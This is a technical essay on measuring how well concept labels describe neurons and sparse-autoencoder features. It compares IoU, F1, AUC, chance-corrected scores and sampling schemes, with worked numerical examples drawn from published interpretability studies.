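The conference slides for *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* add a fourth network, EfficientViT, for which the figure is 26%. Beam search thus returns the wrong formula fairly often, usually with at least one wrong concept, but the loss in IoU is tiny. A better search can't improve the match for a unit whose best formula has an IoU of 0.04.

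### When the best formula is still a poor label

IoU can give the same score to labels that mean different things, which is a failure of the measure. For one unit, beam search returned "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which suggests that the unit does not respond to ball pits in dining rooms. The dataset contains no ball pits in dining rooms, so this can't be checked. The guaranteed search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which does not imply this. La Rosa and Gilpin count the untestable suggestion as a flaw of beam search. But the two formulas cover exactly the same pixels, so IoU gives no reason to prefer either, however thorough the search.

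A formula can have a high IoU and still explain almost nothing. In the language model Mu and Andreas studied, one unit's formula required a noun in the first sentence and excluded a few words, such as "sleeping" and "nobody", from the second. Mu and Andreas describe this unit's meaning as unclear, yet its formula had an IoU of 0.586, compared with 0.465 for the unit for "nobody". Nearly every sentence has a noun, so the formula probably covers most of the dataset, and any unit that is active on most inputs would match it well. A more thorough search would not solve this problem, because it would find such formulas more reliably.

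### Labels for concepts that nobody has annotated

If the vocabulary lacks the right concept, the remedy is to add it. This used to require paying people to outline the concept in thousands of images. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) instead uses an open-vocabulary segmentation model, which takes any list of words and marks the pixels that fit each one. One unit in a scene classifier seemed to respond to shops, but the annotated dataset had no label for them, so the search returned a related label for trade names and brand names, with an IoU of 0.093. After La Rosa and Gilpin added the missing concepts and generated new masks, the formula included those concepts and the IoU rose. A badly chosen addition does no harm if its masks match the unit less well than those of the existing concepts, because the search leaves it out.

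They tested the generated masks on images people had already annotated. The scores below are for the highest of five activation ranges in 512 units of a ResNet18.

| Source of masks | IoU | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 0.070 | 0.183 | 0.137 |
| Open-vocabulary model | 0.079 | 0.214 | 0.139 |

The generated masks gave slightly higher scores, but this doesn't mean they are more accurate, because each set of labels was scored on its own masks. If the segmentation model and the unit make the same mistake, a wrong label gets a high IoU. For example, the model often marked vertical tanks as arcade machines, so a unit for tanks could be labeled "arcade machine". In this activation range, only 56% of the concepts in the formulas were the same for both kinds of mask. Some differences were harmless, such as "CD player" and "video player" for what was probably the same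 object.

Generated masks are most useful where no suitable annotations exist. La Rosa and Gilpin studied a network that identifies bird species, using photographs of birds that had no human-drawn masks. When they tested the network on annotated photographs of everyday scenes instead, one of the best matches for a unit was "pool table", with an IoU of 0.33. The unit's activations did overlap with pool tables in those photographs, but we learn little from this about how the unit helps to identify birds.

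They also tried a segmentation model with a fixed vocabulary, whose labels for this network were often as general as "bird" or "animal". In the highest activation range, these labels had a mean recall of 0.67 but a precision of only 0.03, so their IoU was also 0.03. The open-vocabulary labels, drawn from a vocabulary of species, colours and body parts, had lower recall (0.19) but higher precision (0.13) and IoU (0.08).

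La Rosa and Gilpin then asked 100 people to rate the labels from 1 to 5, showing them samples of the regions that activated each unit. The fixed vocabulary scored 3.8 for how well its concepts matched those regions, and the open vocabulary scored 3.3. The raters saw only activating regions, so they had little reason to give "bird" a low rating for being too broad. But the open vocabulary scored higher for how relevant its concepts were to identifying species, at 4.3 compared with 2.6 for the fixed one.

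## F1 and IoU when units or concepts are rare or very common

A unit and a concept can agree on nearly every input just because both are rare. If a unit is active on 1% of photographs and an unrelated concept appears in 1% of them, the two agree on about 98% of the photographs, almost always because the unit is inactive and the concept is absent. F1 and IoU leave out these true negatives, so they are useful for exposing wrong labels for rare units. But leaving them out also makes F1 and IoU depend on how often the unit fires, and for very common units they favour labels with almost no content.

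### Random errors in the labels of a rare concept

Suppose a unit is active on 100 of 10,000 photographs, and these are exactly the photographs of dogs. Someone then adds the label "dog" to 100 other photographs at random. Recall stays at 1, precision falls to 0.5, and IoU falls from 1 to 0.5. Accuracy, the share of inputs on which unit and label agree, hardly changes:

accuracy = (b + d) / (b + u + c + d)

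Here d is the number of inputs in the "neither" cell, and b, u and c are the numbers in "both", "unit only" and "concept only", as before. Accuracy falls from 1 to 0.99, which is also the accuracy of a label that applies to no photograph.

Oikarinen and colleagues derive how several measures change when a perfect label loses half its positives at random or gains enough to double them. In their results, γ is the concept's original frequency.

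| Measure | After removing half the labels | After doubling the labels |
|---|---|---|
| IoU | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Accuracy | 1 − γ/2 | 1 − γ |
| Balanced accuracy, unit as truth | 0.75 | 1 − γ/(2(1 − γ)) |
| Balanced accuracy, concept as truth | 1 − γ/(2(2 − γ)) | 0.75 |

More generally, adding a fraction p of the original number of labels reduces IoU to 1/(1 + p), F1 to 2/(2 + p) and accuracy to 1 − pγ. Only accuracy depends on γ, and the drop in accuracy shrinks toward zero as the concept gets rarer.

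Balanced accuracy is a common attempt to fix accuracy. With the unit as truth, it averages the share of active inputs that have the label and the share of inactive inputs that lack it. Missing labels then lower the score, but extra labels barely change it. The 100 false labels in the example cover only about 1% of the 9,900 inactive photographs, so balanced accuracy falls by just 0.005. If the concept is the truth instead, extra labels lower the score, but missing ones barely change it.

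Oikarinen and colleagues checked the formulas with simulated units active on between 49.9% and 0.01% of 500,000 inputs. For units active on 49.9% of inputs, doubling the number of inputs labeled with the concept lowered accuracy by 0.499, as much as it lowered IoU. For units active on 0.01%, accuracy fell by only 0.0001, while IoU still fell by about 0.5. This difference is especially important for sparse autoencoders, whose training pushes features to activate rarely.

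### Equal error rates, unequal scores

F1 and IoU are independent of frequency only for labels that start out perfect. For imperfect labels, they depend heavily on the unit's firing rate. In a hypothetical example, three units, each with its own label, are tested on 100,000 photographs. Each unit's concept appears in 90% of the photographs that activate the unit and in 1% of those that do not.

| Firing rate | Both | Unit only | Concept only | IoU | F1 |
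|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,000 | 1,000 | 900 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 1% | 900 | 100 | 990 | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| 0.1% | 90 | 10 | 999 | 0.08 | 0.15 |

Recall is 0.9 in every row. The scores fall because 1% of the inactive photographs is a small number next to 9,000 matches but a large one next to 90. With R for recall, f for the share of inactive inputs that have the concept and α for the firing rate,

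IoU = Rα / (α + f(1 − α))

When α is much smaller than f, the IoU is roughly Rα/f, so a unit that fires a tenth as often has about a tenth of the IoU.

There is a good case for letting the score fall as the unit gets rarer. For the rarest unit, 1,089 photographs have the concept and only 90 of them activate the unit, so predicting from the label that the unit will fire would be wrong eleven times out of twelve. A measure that gave this label the same score as the one in the first row would not reflect those errors.

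On the other hand, all three concepts are 90 times as common among active photographs as among inactive ones, so in that sense the units are equally selective. *Master your Metrics with Calibration* (Siblini et al., 2019) shows how the makeup of the data alone can change the result. Randomly removing half of the positive examples lowers precision but leaves recall and the false-positive rate unchanged. Similarly, randomly discarding nine-tenths of the inactive photographs in the middle row would raise IoU from 0.45 to 0.82 for the same unit and label.

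False matches may also come from errors in the photographs' labels. Suppose a model supplies the concept labels and wrongly marks 1% of the photographs that lack the concept as containing it. A unit that is active on 0.1% of photographs and matches the true concept perfectly will have an IoU of about 0.09. If the unit were active on 10% of photographs instead, its IoU would be about 0.92. Low scores for rare units are therefore weaker evidence against a match when the photographs' labels are noisy.

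I think the argument for counting every false match is the stronger one when a researcher chooses a label for one unit, because the unit's firing rate is the same for every candidate label. The argument about comparability is stronger when someone compares groups of units that fire at different rates, such as the features of two sparse autoencoders. A lower mean IoU could then reflect rarer firing rather than worse labels. Top-α thresholding avoids this problem within a study by giving every unit the same firing rate, but not between studies that use different values of α.

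### The overlap to expect by chance

Frequency also determines how high a worthless label scores. For a unit with firing rate α and an unrelated concept with frequency γ, the IoU expected by chance is about αγ / (α + γ − αγ), as in the discussion of the 0.04 cut-off. The matching value for F1 is

F1 by chance = 2αγ / (α + γ)

The table shows these values for pairs in which the unit and concept are equally common, along with the lowest possible IoU.

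| Rate of each | IoU by chance | F1 by chance | Lowest possible IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.80 |

The last column rises above zero because two sets that each cover 90% of the inputs must overlap on at least 80% of them. An IoU of 0.81 between two such sets would mean that the unit fires slightly less often when the concept is present than when it is absent. An IoU of 0.3 between two sets that each cover 1% of the inputs is about 60 times the value expected by chance.

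Measured values for rare concepts are similarly low. *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (Bykov, Kopf and colleagues, 2023) took an object detector's output units, whose correct labels are known, and scored each against its correct label and a random wrong one. Mean IoU was 0.84 for the correct labels and 0.008 for the wrong ones. Without α and γ, a reader can't tell where in such a range an IoU lies.

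### Labels for units that are almost always active

The label "anything", like "any image" earlier, has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the unit's firing rate, which gives

IoU of "anything" = α

F1 of "anything" = 2α / (1 + α)

If a label applies to every input, its F1 is 0.02 for a unit that is active on 1% of inputs, and nobody would choose it. For a unit that is active on 90%, the same label has a precision of 0.9 and an F1 of 0.95, which would be hard to beat with an informative label. Suppose the unit is active on 900 of 1,000 photographs, including all 600 that show indoor scenes. The label "indoor" then has an F1 of only 0.80.

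The useful information about such a unit is in the few inputs that leave it inactive. Suppose the 100 inactive photographs are exactly those taken at night. The label "NOT night" would score 1, but a search over single concepts would miss it. A simple remedy is to compare each concept with the inactive set. "Night" then has an IoU of 1, and "anything" has an IoU of 0.1, because the inactive set is only a tenth of the photographs.

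This problem depends on the threshold. A unit can easily be very common if every activation above zero counts, especially in layers without ReLU, but never if only the top 0.5% of activations count.

### When adding random labels raises the score

"Anything" is the extreme case of a more general weakness. Suppose someone adds the concept label at random to a fraction q of the inputs that lack it. This moves qu inputs from "unit only" to "both" and qd inputs from "neither" to "concept only". As with a concept joined by OR, only the newly labelled inactive inputs enlarge the union:

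new IoU = (b + qu) / (b + u + c + qd)

The new IoU lies between the old one and u/d. It is therefore higher than the old one exactly when

u/d > IoU

which is the condition that Oikarinen and colleagues give. It doesn't depend on q, so if a little padding helps, more helps further, until every input has the label and the concept has become "anything". Since "anything" has an IoU of α, padding raises a label's score exactly when its IoU is below the unit's firing rate. That is an easy check to make, because it needs no counts beyond those already in the score.

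The dog label from the example with 1,000 photographs passes the check. Its IoU is 0.57, the unit's firing rate is 0.05, and u/d is 10/930, or 0.01. Adding the label "dog" to a tenth of the 940 photographs without dogs raises the overlap from 40 to 41 and the union from 70 to 163, so IoU drops to 0.25.

Now suppose a unit labeled "chair" is active on 800 of 1,000 photographs. Chairs appear in 100 of the photographs, and the unit is active on 90 of those.

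| Label | Both | Unit only | Concept only | Neither | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | 90 | 710 | 10 | 190 | 0.11 |
| Chair, plus half of the other photographs | 445 | 355 | 105 | 95 | 0.49 |
| Anything | 800 | 0 | 200 | 0 | 0.80 |

Here u/d is 710/190, or about 3.7, and random labels more than quadruple the score, even though they contain no information about the unit except that it fires often.

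Random removal is different. If someone deletes a fraction p of the concept's labels, IoU becomes

(1 − p)b / (b + u + (1 − p)c)

which is always lower than before as long as b is above zero. Random errors can thus make an over-broad label look better than the right one, but they cannot do the same for an over-narrow label.

At Network Dissection's firing rate of 0.5%, padding can raise a label's IoU only if that IoU is below about 0.005, far under the method's cut-off of 0.04. Padding is a greater risk for methods with larger active sets. The lowest activation range of La Rosa and colleagues had a mean IoU of 0.27, so a label with that score would gain from padding if its range covered more than 27% of the pixels. A search that joins concepts with OR can have much the same effect by adding large concepts unrelated to the unit, even though nobody adds labels at random in practice.

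### Subtracting chance and the Matthews coefficient

If chance inflates a score, one can subtract the chance value and rescale so that a perfect match still scores 1:

corrected F1 = (F1 − chance) / (1 − chance)

This equals Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between two raters. Unrelated labels score about 0 and "anything" scores exactly 0 at every firing rate. Padding a label with random photographs can no longer raise its score if the label starts above chance. In the chair example, giving the label to half of the other photographs lowers corrected F1 from 0.027 to 0.021.

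The same correction works less well for IoU. The corrected IoU of the chair label rises slightly with the padding, from 0.015 to 0.016. After correction, F1 and IoU also no longer rank every pair of labels alike, because

corrected IoU = corrected F1 / (2 − F1)

and the uncorrected F1 in the denominator still rewards broad labels for common units. Anyone who wants to correct for chance should therefore start from F1.

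The Matthews coefficient is an alternative that uses all four cells from the start:

Matthews coefficient = (bd − uc) / √((b + u)(b + c)(u + d)(c + d))

The Matthews coefficient is the Pearson correlation between two lists of yes-or-no values. It ranges from −1 to 1 and is 0 for unrelated sets. Swapping both active with inactive and "concept present" with "concept absent" leaves it unchanged, so common units need no special treatment. For the unit that is active on 900 photographs, "indoor" scores 0.41. For "anything", the formula gives 0/0, which people usually count as 0. Padding always lowers a positive Matthews coefficient, and for the chair label it falls from 0.08 to 0.03.

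For rare units, when d is much larger than the other three cells, the Matthews coefficient is close to √(PR), the geometric mean of precision and recall. It is therefore more lenient than F1 towards labels such as "Dalmatian" in the earlier example, which had perfect precision but very low recall. A researcher may want to account for chance without wanting this leniency.

Dividing the observed overlap by the overlap expected by chance is riskier than subtracting the chance overlap from it. In *Discovery of Natural Language Concepts in Individual Units of CNNs* (2019), Na, Choe and colleagues tried labelling units in text networks with words and phrases using pointwise mutual information, the logarithm of the ratio of observed to chance overlap. Long phrases always scored highest, even in early layers where each unit receives too few characters to detect one. Na and colleagues attribute this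 to the measure's known tendency to give rare items very high scores.

The observed overlap divided by γ is precision, so the ratio is precision divided by α. For a single unit α is constant, so pointwise mutual information ranks labels exactly as precision does and has the same problem. A phrase that occurs in only one sentence gets the highest possible score if that sentence activates the unit.

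Na and colleagues instead repeated each phrase until it filled a sentence of average length, and measured how strongly the unit responded. The phrase's frequency then doesn't affect the result, but the result shows only that the phrase can activate the unit, not how much of the unit's activity the phrase explains.

### Precision-recall-gain and a fixed reference rate

Flach and Kull (2015), in *Precision-Recall-Gain Curves*, accept that true negatives should not count in many applications but criticise the usual way of summarising precision and recall. They rescale both measures against π, the fraction of inputs that are positive:

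precision gain = (P − π) / ((1 − π)P)

recall gain = (R − π) / ((1 − π)R)

Each gain is 0 when the original measure equals π and 1 when the measure equals 1. The same formula applied to F1 gives the arithmetic mean of the precision and recall gains. With the unit as truth, π is the firing rate α. "Anything" then has a precision gain of 0 and a recall gain of 1, so its F1 gain is 0.5 for every unit, however often the unit fires.

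For very common units, this widens differences that F1 compresses. At a firing rate of 90%, F1 scores of 0.95 and 0.98 become gains of about 0.5 and 0.8. For rare units, it shrinks differences. When π is 0.001, precisions of 0.1 and 0.9 become gains of 0.991 and 0.9999. Siblini et al. call the area under the gain curve "hardly usable" in extremely imbalanced settings, using fraud data with 0.3% positive cases as an example. The original code also has known faults and has not been maintained for years, according to *meval* (2025), a toolbox for analysing model performance that includes a new implementation.

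A more direct way to remove the dependence on frequency is to calculate what the score would be at an agreed firing rate. *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves* (2020) shows how to adjust precision, the F-measure and the two gains for a different ratio of positives to negatives. To adjust IoU, one can keep R and f and replace α in the formula above with the agreed rate.

The next table applies each remedy to the three units with equal error rates. The last column uses a reference rate of 50%.

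| Firing rate | F1 | Corrected F1 | Matthews coefficient | F1 gain | F1 at reference rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.988 | 0.94 |
| 1% | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.994 | 0.94 |
| 0.1% | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.994 | 0.94 |

Subtracting chance overlap changes almost nothing for rare sets, because their chance overlap is already tiny. The Matthews coefficient still falls, though more slowly than F1. These two remedies therefore deal with common units and padding, but most of the dependence on firing rate remains.

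The reference rate makes the three units' scores equal, but it also hides most of the false matches. Suppose the rarest unit has a second candidate label, which covers 80 of its 100 active photographs and only 10 inactive ones. Its real F1 is 0.84, compared with 0.15 for the first label, which covers 90 active photographs and 999 inactive ones. At the reference rate, the first label scores 0.94 and the second 0.89, so the much worse label gets the higher score. A reference rate is reasonable for comparing groups of units whose labels are already settled, but not for choosing the labels.

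### INVERT's case for AUC

Bykov and colleagues' method, INVERT, replaces IoU with AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that a random input with the concept activates the unit more strongly than a random input without it. A perfect label scores 1 and an unrelated one about 0.5, however rare or common the concept is. AUC needs no activation threshold, and INVERT needs only a record of whether each image contains the concept, not outlines of objects. Like Mu and Andreas, Bykov and colleagues use beam search to combine concepts into formulas. By default, they exclude any formula that covers more than half of the images, such as one that matches every image.

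They compared the labels that AUC and IoU select for two layers of a ResNet18 trained to classify scenes. The figures are averages over all units in a layer.

| Layer and length of label | Measure used to choose | Mean IoU | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 4, one concept | IoU | 0.058 | 0.84 |
| Layer 4, one concept | AUC | 0.006 | 0.90 |
| Layer 4, three concepts | IoU | 0.085 | 0.82 |
| Layer 4, three concepts | AUC | 0.003 | 0.998 |
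| Layer 3, one concept | IoU | 0.012 | 0.55 |
| Layer 3, one concept | AUC | 0.001 | 0.88 |

IoU and AUC clearly select different labels. Across concepts with an IoU above zero, the average correlation between a unit's IoU and AUC scores ranged from 0.21 to 0.34, depending on the layer and network. The layer 3 result is bad for IoU, because the labels it selected barely separate images with the concept from images without it. But the mean IoU of these labels is 0.012, well below Network Dissection's cut-off, so that method would reject most of them.

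Bykov and colleagues then looked at Neuron 269 in layer 4. The concepts with the highest IoU included "nursery", "cradle" and "attic", and those with the highest AUC included "throne room", "indoor apse" and "fur". They compared both lists with the four images that activated the neuron most and judged that the AUC concepts resembled the images much more closely. They concluded that this shows the limits of IoU for evaluating labels.

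This evidence is weak. Like other checks on a unit's top images, it can't show whether "throne room" accounts for the neuron's other activations, and the researchers judged the visual similarity themselves.

The disagreement between IoU and AUC over neuron 205 in layer 3 may come from how each method summarises the activation map, rather than from a flaw in IoU as a measure of overlap. IoU selected "car", while AUC selected "ocean", which had an IoU of 0 even though ocean scenes were among the nine most activating images. INVERT computes AUC from the activation averaged over the whole image, while IoU uses only the highest activations at individual positions. A unit that responds moderately across an entire ocean could therefore have a high average without any position passing the threshold.

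INVERT has a more serious problem, which it shares with balanced accuracy when the concept is treated as the truth. AUC and balanced accuracy are equal when activations are also yes or no and ties count as half. Suppose that half of the 100 dogs in the 10,000 photographs are spaniels, that the dataset has 200 mammals, and that the unit is active on exactly the dogs.

| Label | IoU | AUC, concept as truth (INVERT) | AUC, unit as truth |
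|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Spaniel | 0.5 | 0.997 | 0.75 |
| Mammal | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.995 |

For a rare unit, INVERT's AUC hardly penalises a label that is too narrow, because the 50 dogs that "spaniel" misses are a small fraction of the 9,950 photographs without spaniels. It does penalise labels that are too broad. If the label is instead used to predict the unit's activity, AUC penalises labels that are too narrow but hardly penalises those that are too broad. IoU penalises both errors equally.

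Bykov and colleagues acknowledge that their standard search ignores imbalance and often returns accurate but narrow labels. To address this, they require a label to cover a minimum share of the images. For Neuron 88 in a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they show how the label changes as this minimum rises.

| Label | Share of images | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Recreational vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck | 0.3% | 0.96 |
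| Recreational vehicle OR truck AND NOT pickup | 0.7% | 0.92 |
| Public transport OR motor vehicle AND NOT car | 1.6% | 0.82 |

AUC always favours the first label, so the researcher has to choose the minimum another way. With IoU, the unit's active set determines which breadth fits best, but the researcher has to choose the activation threshold instead.

The layer 4 results above are also consistent with this weakness. When INVERT moved from one concept to three, mean AUC rose to almost 1 while mean IoU halved, probably because the search had found formulas that cover very few images.

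Another of INVERT's examples shows that a neuron can have a high AUC for a concept and still respond strongly to many images without it. Bykov and colleagues added 50 images with Chinese watermarks and 50 with Latin ones to 50,000 ImageNet photographs. The label of one neuron changed from "African chameleon" to "Chinese text", with an AUC of 0.99. This was useful to learn, because Chinese watermarks are a known source of errors in ImageNet models. But an AUC of 0.99 means that, on average, about 1% of the other images, or about 500, activate the neuron more strongly than a randomly chosen image with Chinese text. These images, ten times as many as the label covers, may activate the neuron for some other reason. Alternatively, a few Chinese watermarks that activate it only weakly could account for most of the gap between 0.99 and a perfect AUC of 1.

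INVERT did well on output neurons, where the correct label is known. On three ImageNet classifiers, it identified the right class for 73% to 87% of the neurons, compared with 19% to 20% for Network Dissection. But each of these neurons outputs one number for the whole image, so IoU over pixels is a poor fit for them, and Bykov and colleagues had to make the masks for Network Dissection from rectangles drawn around the objects. On two image segmentation models, whose outputs are maps, the gap nearly disappeared. INVERT scored 98.8% and Network Dissection 95.1% on one, and both scored 95.2% on the other.

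Bykov and colleagues also worry that the small IoU scores of Network Dissection's labels might be due to chance. AUC is directly related to the Mann–Whitney test, which gives the probability of a difference in activations at least this large if the concept were unrelated to the unit. The test helps reject bad labels, such as one in their paper with a p-value of 0.35. But a low p-value is weaker evidence for a label chosen from many candidates. INVERT searches 1,473 single ImageNet concepts before it builds any formulas, and for a unit unrelated to all of them, about 74 would pass the test by chance at the usual level of 0.05. In a large dataset, even a weak association can easily pass, so a label that does may still have very low precision or recall.

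## Estimating F1 from a limited number of labelled inputs

Recall is cheap to measure because it needs labels only for the active inputs. F1 also needs the size of the concept set. With R for recall,

F1 = 2R|A| / (|A| + |C|)

The researcher can find |A| without any labels by running the dataset through the network. But |C| also counts inputs that have the concept and leave the unit inactive, and these can be anywhere in the rest of the dataset. IoU also depends on |C|, so it has the same problem.

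In their study of crowd-sourced evaluation, Oikarinen and colleagues paid each worker 0.4 cents per image. They estimate that having three workers judge each of the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set would cost $600 for a single pair of unit and label. If the unit is active on 0.5% of the images, labelling only those images, which is enough to measure recall, would cost $3.

The cost also grows with the number of labels to check. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 sparse autoencoders and scored the labels of 1,000 features from each. Paying people $600 to check each label would cost $54 million. Wang and colleagues used a language model as the judge, which is far cheaper, but with 90,000 labels any judge still has to work from a sample.

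### Weighting a sample to represent the whole dataset

A uniform random sample is representative, but it's inefficient for rare concepts. If a concept appears in one image in a thousand, a random sample of 90 images has a 91% chance of containing no examples of it.

A better plan is to label more of the informative inputs and then correct for the uneven sampling. In the example with 1,000 photographs, the unit is active on 50, of which 40 show dogs, and inactive on another 20 that show dogs. Suppose a researcher labels all 50 active photographs and a random 95 of the 950 inactive ones. Each inactive photograph in the sample then represents ten in the dataset. On average the sample will contain two of the missed dogs, which gives the correct F1, but it can easily contain more or fewer by chance.

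| Dogs among the 95 inactive photographs | Estimated number of missed dogs | Estimated F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 40 | 0.62 |

The sample will contain none of the missed dogs about 12% of the time, and the label will then seem to have perfect precision.

Importance sampling extends this idea by giving every input its own chance of selection. Let q be the chance of picking a particular input on each draw, and n the number of draws. Then

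estimated |C| = (1/n) × sum of c/q over the draws

estimated |A∩C| = (1/n) × sum of ac/q over the draws

where a is 1 if the unit is active on the input and 0 otherwise, and c is 1 if the input has the concept and 0 otherwise. An input that is ten times as likely to come up counts for a tenth as much each time, so the two effects cancel and both estimates are correct on average. F1 is a ratio that includes both estimates, so it can still be slightly off on average in a small sample, but this error shrinks as the sample grows. Every input must have some chance of selection, because no weight can make up for inputs that never come up.

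The estimate varies least when each input's chance of selection is proportional to its contribution to the sum. Oikarinen and colleagues estimated the correlation between a unit's activations and a concept. The images that contribute most to this correlation usually activate the unit strongly and show the concept. They didn't know in advance which images showed it, so they selected images using predictions from SigLIP, a model that scores how well an image fits a text. SigLIP's mistakes make the estimate noisier but don't bias it, because people still supply the labels used to compute it.

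They tested this on units in a ResNet-50 for which ImageNet's class labels gave the true correlation. Importance sampling needed about a thirtieth as many labelled images as uniform sampling to reach the same error. A small trial with paid workers, covering five neurons with 300 images each and nine workers per image, gave a similar reduction.

The thirtyfold saving applies to correlation, and the best sampling rule for F1 is somewhat different. Every input with the concept affects |C|, whether or not the unit is active on it, so the rule should favour all inputs that probably have the concept. Oikarinen and colleagues also tried choosing images by activation alone, which still did much better than uniform sampling. For F1 this would be risky, because it would seldom select a photograph of a dog on which the unit is inactive, and any such photograph it did select would have a very large weight.

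### Mistakes by the people who label the inputs

The workers in the trial gave the wrong answer about 13% of the time. At this error rate, workers can apply the label for a rare concept wrongly more often than correctly. If one of them labelled all 1,000 photographs in the dog example, about 121 of the 930 photographs in the "neither" cell would get a false dog label, and F1 would fall from 0.73 to about 0.32. Weighting doesn't help, because the sample of 95 inactive photographs would contain about 12 false dog labels, each counting as ten.

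Oikarinen and colleagues use Bayes' rule to combine the workers' answers with a prior probability that the image shows the concept. With a prior of 1%, two independent yes answers raise the probability only to 31%, because two mistakes are still more likely than a real example. With a prior of 50% from SigLIP, the same two answers raise the probability to 98%. Using SigLIP's estimates as priors cut the number of judgements needed by about another factor of five. With both reductions, testing one label for one unit took 90 images, with two workers per image, and cost 72 cents. In their trial, estimates from samples of this size were off by about 12% of the true correlation on average.

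However, the prior can have a large effect on the result. In the main study, the best labelling method for a vision transformer had a mean correlation of 0.15 when every image had the same prior and 0.24 when SigLIP supplied the priors, even though the workers' answers were identical. That method had also used SigLIP to choose its labels, so SigLIP's mistakes could affect both the label and its evaluation. The method came first with either prior, which makes the ranking more believable than the size of the scores.

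### Samples with equal numbers of active and inactive inputs

Many evaluations of language model features use a balanced sample, with as many active inputs as inactive ones, and calculate F1 without weights. This can produce an excellent score for a very poor label. Take a label that applies to 90% of a unit's active inputs and 5% of its inactive inputs. In a sample of 100 of each,

F1 = 2 × 90 / (2 × 90 + 10 + 5) = 0.92

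Now suppose that the unit is active on only 0.1% of all inputs. Out of 100,000 inputs, 100 are active and 99,900 are inactive, and the label applies to 90 of the first group and 4,995 of the second:

F1 = 2 × 90 / (2 × 90 + 10 + 4,995) = 0.03

Recall is 0.9 in both calculations. Precision drops from 0.95 to below 0.02 because the balanced sample includes all kinds of inactive inputs but far too few of them. A balanced sample in effect gives F1 for a unit that fires half the time, which is the 50% reference rate from the discussion of rare units.

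The worthless label "anything" also does well, with an F1 of 0.67 on every balanced sample. For this unit, its F1 on the full dataset would be only 0.002.

If the paper reports the unit's firing rate, α, a reader can correct the score. With f for the share of inactive inputs that have the label,

F1 = 2Rα / (α + Rα + f(1 − α))

But a small sample gives too imprecise an estimate of f for this to help much when the unit rarely fires. The next table assumes 50 active and 50 inactive inputs, a recall of 0.9 and a firing rate of 0.1%.

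| Inactive inputs with the label | F1 on the balanced sample | F1 after correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 50 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 1 of 50 | 0.94 | 0.08 |
| 5 of 50 | 0.90 | 0.02 |

A single false match changes the label's estimated quality from excellent to nearly useless. Even with no false matches in the sample, the true value of f could be as high as about 6%, so the first row doesn't show that the label is good. If the label's precision for this unit were around 0.5, a researcher would need about 11,000 random inactive inputs to expect even ten false matches.

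Samples that mix top-activating and random text, like those Bills and colleagues used, can also miss a unit's ordinary activations. If a unit is active on 1% of excerpts, a sample of five top-activating and five random excerpts will include an ordinary activation only about 5% of the time. Nearly all the evidence about recall then comes from the strongest activations, and reweighting the ten excerpts can't make up for the missing ordinary activations.

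A reader also needs to check how a paper calculates its score. Wang and colleagues describe their interpretability score, from the SAEBench benchmark, as the "average precision" of the judge's predictions, but their formula gives accuracy, the share of sequences the judge classified correctly. On a balanced sample, a judge that always gives the same answer has an accuracy of 0.5.

### What weighting by frequency corrects

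Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, report F1 from balanced samples and then adjust it for frequency. They studied sparse autoencoders and transcoders, a related design, modified so that every feature is either 0 or 1. Binary features need no activation threshold, and they can't have a clear meaning at high activations but a muddled one at low activations.

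Llama 3.1, a language model, labelled each of 400 features after seeing 40 passages that activated the feature. It then judged 50 other passages that activated the feature and 50 random ones that didn't. In the "detection" task, it used the label to decide whether the feature was active anywhere in the passage, and in the "fuzzing" task, whether it was active on a highlighted token.

Quirke and colleagues chose F1 over accuracy because features are inactive far more often than they are active, which can make accuracy misleading. That is a good reason to use F1 on a full dataset, but their sample has equal numbers of passages where the feature is active and inactive, so F1 computed on it doesn't reflect the original imbalance.

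Their frequency adjustment gives more weight to features that fire more often. They don't state a formula, but the natural reading is a weighted average:

weighted F1 = (sum of firing rate × F1) / (sum of firing rates)

This weighting changes how much each feature contributes to the average but doesn't change any feature's F1. Suppose one feature fires on 10% of inputs and another on 0.1%, and the labels for both have the error rates from the earlier example. Each feature has an F1 of 0.92 on a balanced sample, so the average is 0.92 with any weights. On the full dataset, F1 would be 0.77 for the first feature and 0.03 for the second, with a weighted average of 0.76. Weighting reduces the influence of the rare features, whose balanced scores are the most inflated, but it doesn't correct their precision.

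The weighted average measures how well the labels describe a typical activation rather than a typical feature. These results are for transcoders trained on SmolLM2-1.7B, a small language model, and "continuous" refers to ordinary transcoders.

| Task and average | Binary | Continuous |
|---|---|---|
| Detection, unweighted | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| Detection, weighted | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Fuzzing, unweighted | 0.88 | 0.78 |
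| Fuzzing, weighted | 0.80 | 0.66 |

Weighting lowers both binary scores. In a smaller model, where Quirke and colleagues ran most of their experiments, it often made the binary transcoders score below the continuous ones. Some binary features in that model were active on more than half of all tokens and had no clear meaning, while no continuous feature was active on more than 10%. These features have little effect on an unweighted average, which counts them no more than features that hardly ever fire. Quirke and colleagues conclude that binary features are not worth using for most purposes.

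The continuous transcoders' detection score of 0.67 is what a judge would get by answering yes to every passage. The labels may still have some value, since a cautious judge can have a low F1 and still be right most of the time. Someone used to F1 scores on full datasets would probably think 0.67 is much better than it is.

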